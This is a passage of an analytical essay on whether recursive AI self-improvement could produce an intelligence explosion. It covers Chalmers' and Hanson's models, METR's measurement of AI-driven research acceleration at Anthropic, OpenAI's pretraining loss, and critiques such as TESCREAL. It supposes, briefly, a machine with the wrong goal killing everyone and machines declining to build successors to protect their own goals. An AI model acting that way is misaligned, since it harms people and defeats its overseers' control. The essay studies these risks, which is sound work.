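The first premise raises the question of what "intelligence" measures. A machine can be superhuman at mathematics but poor at judging which research project is worth a year's work. Chalmers thought the argument didn't need a single scale of intelligence. It needs some ability that lets a person or machine build machines with more of that ability, and other abilities have to rise along with it. Otherwise, machines might become ever better at designing machines without becoming much better at medicine or politics.

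The second and third premises can fail even if every machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, the next is 5 percent better than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never end, but no machine is more than about 21 percent better than the designers. If every gain is instead 10 percent, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as good as the designers. Chalmers therefore relied on a "proportionality thesis", which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good had assumed something like this without stating it.

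The fourth premise could fail because of a war, a shortage of chips or a law. The machines might also choose not to build more powerful successors. A machine that cared about its goals would have a reason not to build one unless it could make sure the successor shared them, which is the problem people now have with AI. Chalmers claimed only that an explosion would happen if nothing like this prevented it. He also allowed decades for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines, so someone could accept his argument and still reject a forecast of superintelligence within a year or two.

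### How large the returns have to be

The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how quickly AI capability would grow. To model the speed of growth, let r be the number of times AI capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and research speed is proportional to capability.

To double capability, the machines must multiply the total research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the machines are now twice as fast, so it takes

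2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Successive doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … | About 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, … | 1,023 years |

With r at 2, growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's infinity point, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. With r at 1, growth is exponential. With r at 0.5, every machine still designs a better one, but each takes twice as long to design as the last, and progress soon almost stops.

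The formula ignores the physical limits that would keep any real machine from becoming infinitely capable. r would also probably fall as researchers used up the easier discoveries. An explosion that eventually stopped could still matter a great deal, because five doublings would make AI 32 times as capable.

### One machine or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and thought it was open. In 2007 he had compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and in 2013 he added a detail from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, even with the same number of new neutrons. How fast a runaway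 process grows therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it yields. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its software might finish a round in days, while one that needs a new chip factory would need years.

He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort. If 1,000 units of work bring 3 units of improvement, adding those 3 units to the next round's work raises the improvement only to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single machine contributes more than a tiny share of progress. In an intelligence explosion, one system improves itself much faster than its surroundings improve.

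Yudkowsky gave two main reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. First, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. Second, people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could make comparable changes to itself. The first reason is weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection and programmers find improvements in very different ways. The second is a real difference between people and machines, but it does not show how much machines would gain.

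Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had modeled an economy in which machines slowly take over jobs as computers get cheaper, with no special date on which anyone invents machine intelligence. His simplest version gives the yearly growth rate as

g = (a + s·h + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

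Here a is the growth of general technology (1 percent), h is the growth of the human population (1.5 percent), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 percent, or half every two years). The other letters stand for how much each input contributes to production: s for human labor (0.25), c for computers (0.02) and k for other capital (0.5). These numbers give growth of 4.3 percent a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. If machines can do all human work, labor's 0.25 moves from s to c. Growth then rises to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

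This is an enormous change, but growth does not accelerate without end, because Hanson assumed, to be conservative, that computer prices would keep falling at the same rate whoever did the research. In a variation, technology improves as people and machines gain experience. Lowering the contribution of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without end. So Hanson's framework also allows an explosion, but whether one happens can depend on a tiny change in one number. Yudkowsky objected that the model leaves out the subject of Good's argument, machines smarter than people.

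In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about where an intelligence explosion would happen. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations that competitors buy or copy, so one project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that an AI improving its own design would not depend on the rest of the world in the same way. Hanson's view has fit better so far, because several companies have models of similar ability, and all of them depend on customers, investors and chip factories elsewhere. But much of the research takes place inside those few companies, which use their best models before anyone outside can copy them.

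### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against an intelligence explosion in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argued that it is an extraordinary claim that machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people, and that its supporters had not offered strong enough evidence. He also expected research to get harder as it advances, some steps to delay the rest, and energy and materials to run short.

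One of his examples was Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Ideas clearly got harder to find. But an 18-fold increase is only a little over four doublings of research, and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times in the same period. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Better chips did not automatically produce more researchers. If they had, each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

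This reply shows that rising difficulty alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but not that one will happen in AI, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the amount of research done with it.

Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in results, for instance in chess. This partly depends on how results are measured. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means an expected score of about ten to one, so a steady rise in a player's rating means exponential growth in their odds against a given opponent. A runaway depends on how much faster a better AI does research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

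Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the returns for AI itself. They looked at algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Efficiency had been tripling every year, while the staff and computing power that companies put into research had also roughly tripled every year. That puts r at about 1, right on the border.

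The estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite other figures for the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from 1.5 to 10 times. With those gains, if research inputs tripled each year, r would be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, which covers all three rows of the table.

### Thinking and experiments

The table also assumes that better AI speeds up everything researchers do. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. Automated researchers who worked ten times as fast would still have to share the same chips.

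Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the speed of research, but doubling only the thinking multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4. If only the thinking grows, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1, a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by doublings of 17 and 24 months. Growth that would otherwise have been steady would therefore slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed.

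Economists do not know how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by comparing the relative prices of researchers and computing power with how much of each AI companies used. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Automated researchers might design smaller and more informative experiments, but some methods may work only at a large scale, where testing is expensive.

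Another 2025 study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. If better methods help mainly when companies have more chips, AI could discover many such methods and still need more hardware to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an explanation under which hardware would limit progress less. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, and might find different ones if they had to.

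AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, making one free only halves the cost. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a step that AI cannot improve. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole.

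None of these limits has to be permanent. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. But an intelligence explosion that required building factories and power plants would be slower than one that happened entirely in software, and easier for governments to see and stop.

Cunningham and colleagues combined their estimates to test whether AI progress could accelerate without more staff or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate this way only if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent.

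They compared this with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic's public models had gained 16 points and its staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold increase came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That is below the threshold, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9 percent is an average, and the latest points probably added more than the first. The comparison is good evidence that no runaway was under way during most of that period, but weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

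### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

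METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggested that the points on the graph also fit quite well with a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump could come from training a much larger model, without any help from AI researchers.

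An earlier acceleration is another reason for caution. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, when AI still did little research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress with one good idea. METR needed evidence from inside the company to conclude that AI caused the latest increase.

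METR had evidence about the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, but readers cannot check most of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the evaluators' conclusion that no bottleneck they had observed would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, which bears most directly on whether a runaway is possible, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

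Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the public version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

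In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company developing it hired nobody and bought no chips. If AI only doubled the speed of research once, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. METR's public data cover about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish between the two.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless found the result alarming. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasoned that capability depends on better methods and more computing power. If AI doubles the overall rate of progress by improving only the methods, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Discovering methods takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must be speeding up the labor by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because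 the easiest discoveries have already been made, she estimated that AI now speeds up the labor perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

Cotra warned that if the next models speed up researchers still more, the gains could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her calculation, researchers have to work about ten times as fast for progress to double. On the same assumptions, another tenfold speed-up would make the discovery of methods only about three times as fast again, unless companies also added computing power. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each generation of models speeds up researchers enough to make up for this loss.

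### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss seem more dramatic. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he considers predicting text the main source of a model's intelligence. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

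AI systems doing research could have caused this, but so could human researchers. In another forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. When OpenAI solved its problems, it could have applied all that work together and then trained several larger models in quick succession. That would bend the graph in the same way without any help from AI. The explanation fits the timing well. It also implies that progress would slow once the backlog of ideas ran out, whereas a runaway would continue, so a few more models should help to test it.

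It is also unclear how much a lower loss helps research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, which the loss leaves out, accounted for much of the difference. Conversely, the loss has now broken from its old trend while two indexes of capability have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. Until someone explains the gap, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should not be taken as a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

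### Who leads the research?

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires machines to take over the design work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

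The rise is very fast, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For progress to double, AI would also have to be helping a great deal with the work that people lead. The remaining 74 percent may also include the hardest decisions, in which case AI's share could level off well before 100 percent.

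OpenAI has reported a more literal case of a machine building a machine. According to The Decoder, its GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own and from fairly vague instructions. But the machine in Good's argument designs something better than itself, and Luna was smaller than the model that trained it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that no AI had yet fully designed its own successor without human help.

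In July 2026 researchers published a test of whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave the agents two questions from human research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research, and the original authors rejected both results. The researchers saw the same kinds of failure when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

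This result is compatible with METR's. Agents that can't complete a project alone can still make a company's research much faster by taking over the engineering, while people do the parts that agents struggle with. Those parts would then be among the slow steps that limit acceleration. But the test covered only two questions.

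## Does it matter that these ideas came from science fiction and transhumanism?

Where these ideas came from doesn't change what the measurements at Anthropic mean. But the three people who did most to spread the idea of superhuman machines after Good were Vinge, a science fiction writer, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky, both transhumanists. Critics have argued since 2000 that this history is a reason to distrust the idea.

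### An end-times creed

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, published *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) seven months after Joy's essay. It attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers thought that people were only patterns of information, that subjective experience hardly mattered, and that something like Darwin's theory explained all creativity. They also expected biology and physics to merge with computer science until, perhaps around 2020, computers overwhelmed humanity. Lanier called this last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world.

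He thought the creed did harm even if it was false. He called treating technology as if it ran itself "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who do so stop taking responsibility for what they build. He gave the example of some Americans who borrowed money they did not need because simple computer programs would then give them better credit ratings. He thought they were acting foolishly in a way that made the software look smart.

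Lanier also had a technical objection, which he asked readers to judge separately. He argued that software was not improving along with hardware. His laptop of ten years earlier had indexed its files in an hour, while his much faster new one needed all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He saw no evidence that people could write a program able to start a runaway. Neural networks have greatly weakened this objection, because people do not have to write their abilities line by line, but their success does not address his complaint about responsibility.

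Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison with religion more exact. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies for living in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. In his 2010 book, he described writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil as expecting people to copy their minds into machines and live forever in a cosmos full of perfect intelligence. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, quoted in the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, had already called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds".

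The comparison with ancient apocalypses fits the hopes about AI better than the fears. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* explains that those apocalypses encouraged people in times of persecution by promising that good would win. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good made no such promise, and Yudkowsky feared a machine that would kill everyone, including those who had predicted it.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, argued that the parallels cast doubt on the forecasts themselves, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He acknowledged that Kurzweil and Moravec could reply by pointing to real technical progress. That reply is strong where progress is measurable, as with Moravec's forecast of cheap computing, but much weaker for immortality in a machine, since nobody has uploaded a human mind.

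### The charge of eugenics

The best-known recent critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped to expose racial bias in face-analysis software, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who was once a transhumanist. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the outlook of the Extropians' email list
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about
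- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good
- longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist and soon afterward became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The first wave of eugenicists tried to control who had children. Gebru and Torres see a second wave in the hope of using technology to produce improved people or successors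 to humanity. They argue that the first wave's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI, and that developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

They also make a good argument that does not depend on the history of these ideas. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they doubt that anyone can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it has to carry, but nobody can list every situation that a machine meant to do any task might face. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

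Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, answered in the magazine *Asterisk* with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024). Brennan conceded that the acronym picks out assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but argued that people who share assumptions can still want opposite things, as Republicans and Democrats do even though they agree about elections. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan added that effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

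Brennan thought the real dispute was about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than climate change depends on whether they believe AI could cause extinction within 30 years. This is mostly right, although values also affect what people do about a danger they agree exists.

Other replies were harsher. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, said in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that the TESCREAL account was "highly polemical" and ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that there was good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an online post, traced the critics' language to arguments among twentieth-century theologians. If those origins do not refute Gebru and Torres, a link to Huxley does not refute the people they criticize.

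There are some real links to eugenics. In 1962 Good imagined that specially bred geniuses might help with a limit on machine intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected other developments to overtake such a slow process. In 2023 Bostrom apologized for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. These facts are good evidence about attitudes among the people who founded the field, but Good's argument about machines does not rely on any of them. The argument compares machines with their designers and does not rank groups of people.

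### When did people first imagine ending themselves?

The worry about extinction is also older than transhumanism. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argued that people could not properly think about human extinction while they believed that nature guaranteed the existence of minds. Many earlier thinkers assumed that similar beings already lived on other planets or would arise again if humanity vanished. That confidence faded from the eighteenth century onward. Moynihan distinguished a religious apocalypse, which fulfills a purpose, from extinction, which would have no purpose and leave nobody to find meaning in it.

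Torres's own history, *Human Extinction* (2023), describes several changes in how Western thinkers saw the danger of extinction. In the nineteenth century, physicists concluded that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. In the mid-twentieth century, nuclear weapons convinced many people that humans could destroy themselves much sooner. The shift to worrying about technologies that did not yet exist, which Joy and Bostrom represent, came only around 2000.

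Moynihan worked with Bostrom's institute and Torres became one of its fiercest critics, yet both found the roots of extinction thinking well outside transhumanism. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of universal death from hydrogen bombs in 1955, two years before Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism". Turing had warned about machines in 1951. Wiener and Good wrote within a few years of Huxley, but they drew on work in control systems and codebreaking and did not need his ideas.

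A danger's appearance in science fiction is a poor reason to dismiss it. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. But many other fictional inventions have never been built, so a story cannot show that something is possible.

An idea's origin affects how much weight to give the opinions of people who believe it. If someone would predict a transformation of the world whether or not one was coming, their prediction is not evidence that one is. This is one reason to give the 2008 Oxford survey little weight, but it doesn't apply to measurements of how fast AI models are improving or to arguments whose steps anyone can check.

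### Which claims need transhumanist values?

Concern about human extinction and concern about losing a posthuman future depend on different beliefs, but readers can easily take them for one concern because Bostrom's definition of existential risk combined them.

| Claim | What someone has to believe |
|---|---|
| Machines could become better than people at designing machines | Only facts about machines |
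| A machine with the wrong goal might kill everyone, and people should prevent this | Those facts, and that the lives of people now alive matter |
| Extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive | That it matters whether future people get to exist |
| A permanent end to technological progress would be an existential disaster | That humanity ought to become posthuman |
| Digital minds could replace humanity without a great loss | That such minds would be as valuable as people |

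The warning about AI depends only on the first two claims. Torres, for example, accepts a version of the warning but rejects the last two claims. According to Religion News Service, Torres believes that any attempt to build the transhumanists' utopia will end in human extinction.

A 2013 calculation by Bostrom shows where the third claim makes a difference. He supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives on average. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the same cut would save 83. When the change in risk is tiny, the case for acting therefore depends mostly on future people, and someone who gives them no weight can reasonably ignore the change.

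For larger risks, the case for acting depends much less on the distant future. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an average of 83 million people now alive, enough to justify a great deal of effort. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally think the danger is much greater than one in a billion. Most of them can therefore make their case without longtermism, but they still need good evidence for the probability.

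Longtermists may rely on the arguments about AI risk more than AI safety relies on longtermists. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for that risk failed, the case for putting the distant future ahead of poverty and global health would be weaker.

Transhumanist values matter most in deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. Someone with ordinary values would lose something by giving it up, such as cures that might have saved people now alive. But on Bostrom's definition, giving up technological progress forever would be an existential disaster. That is a strong reason to look for a safe way to proceed, though a weaker one for readers who do not share his goal. Still, transhumanist values do not dictate one policy, since Yudkowsky holds them and wants to shut the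 research down.

### How origins biased the field

Bostrom's 2002 ranking of dangers probably reflected his first audience, at the Foresight Institute. It ranked the misuse of nanotechnology and the shutdown of a simulated universe above engineered diseases, and put runaway global warming last. Someone who started from the records of epidemics and weapons programs would be unlikely to have chosen that order.

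Fiction can distort such lists too. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI, and concludes that people overestimate the danger of autonomous machines wiping out humanity. But fiction may also make extinction seem less likely than it is. Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias". Stories need survivors, so films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with nobody left to fight back.

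The field also had few outsiders to correct it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argued against the worry, although critics often appeared in the media. Some people who heard the warnings went on to build the technology. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders included former OpenAI researchers with ties to effective altruism, and some of its early funding came from that movement. A community that expected superhuman machines, and thought they would be enormously valuable if safe, was more likely to produce such companies than one that only feared them.

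Critics complain most often that this community neglected people whom AI was already harming. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, once said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it justifies neglecting the other issues only if extinction is likely enough and working on them as well would make extinction harder to prevent.

Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro measured the neglect in *Whose Safety?* (2026), using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

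These figures partly reflect how Silva and Oduro defined their terms. They generally counted research on social bias as ethics, and they did not count a catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A better example is a group of papers which found that toxicity filters and some alignment training harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented their findings as ethics, even though safety methods caused the harms.

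The same data do not show that safety research displaced ethics research at these conferences. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at 5 to 7 percent of the total, while safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. Extinction scenarios did not take up much of the safety research either. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Conference papers are weak evidence about money or political attention, where the displacement could still be large.

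Company policies are clearer evidence that some harms were left out. The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for loss of control and for help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Most have none for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. A company might have to act under its own framework if a model could help someone make a pathogen, but not if the model disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs. Laws against discrimination already cover some of these cases, which is a reason to leave discrimination out of a policy on catastrophes. But those laws are little help to applicants who never learn that a model treated them unfairly.
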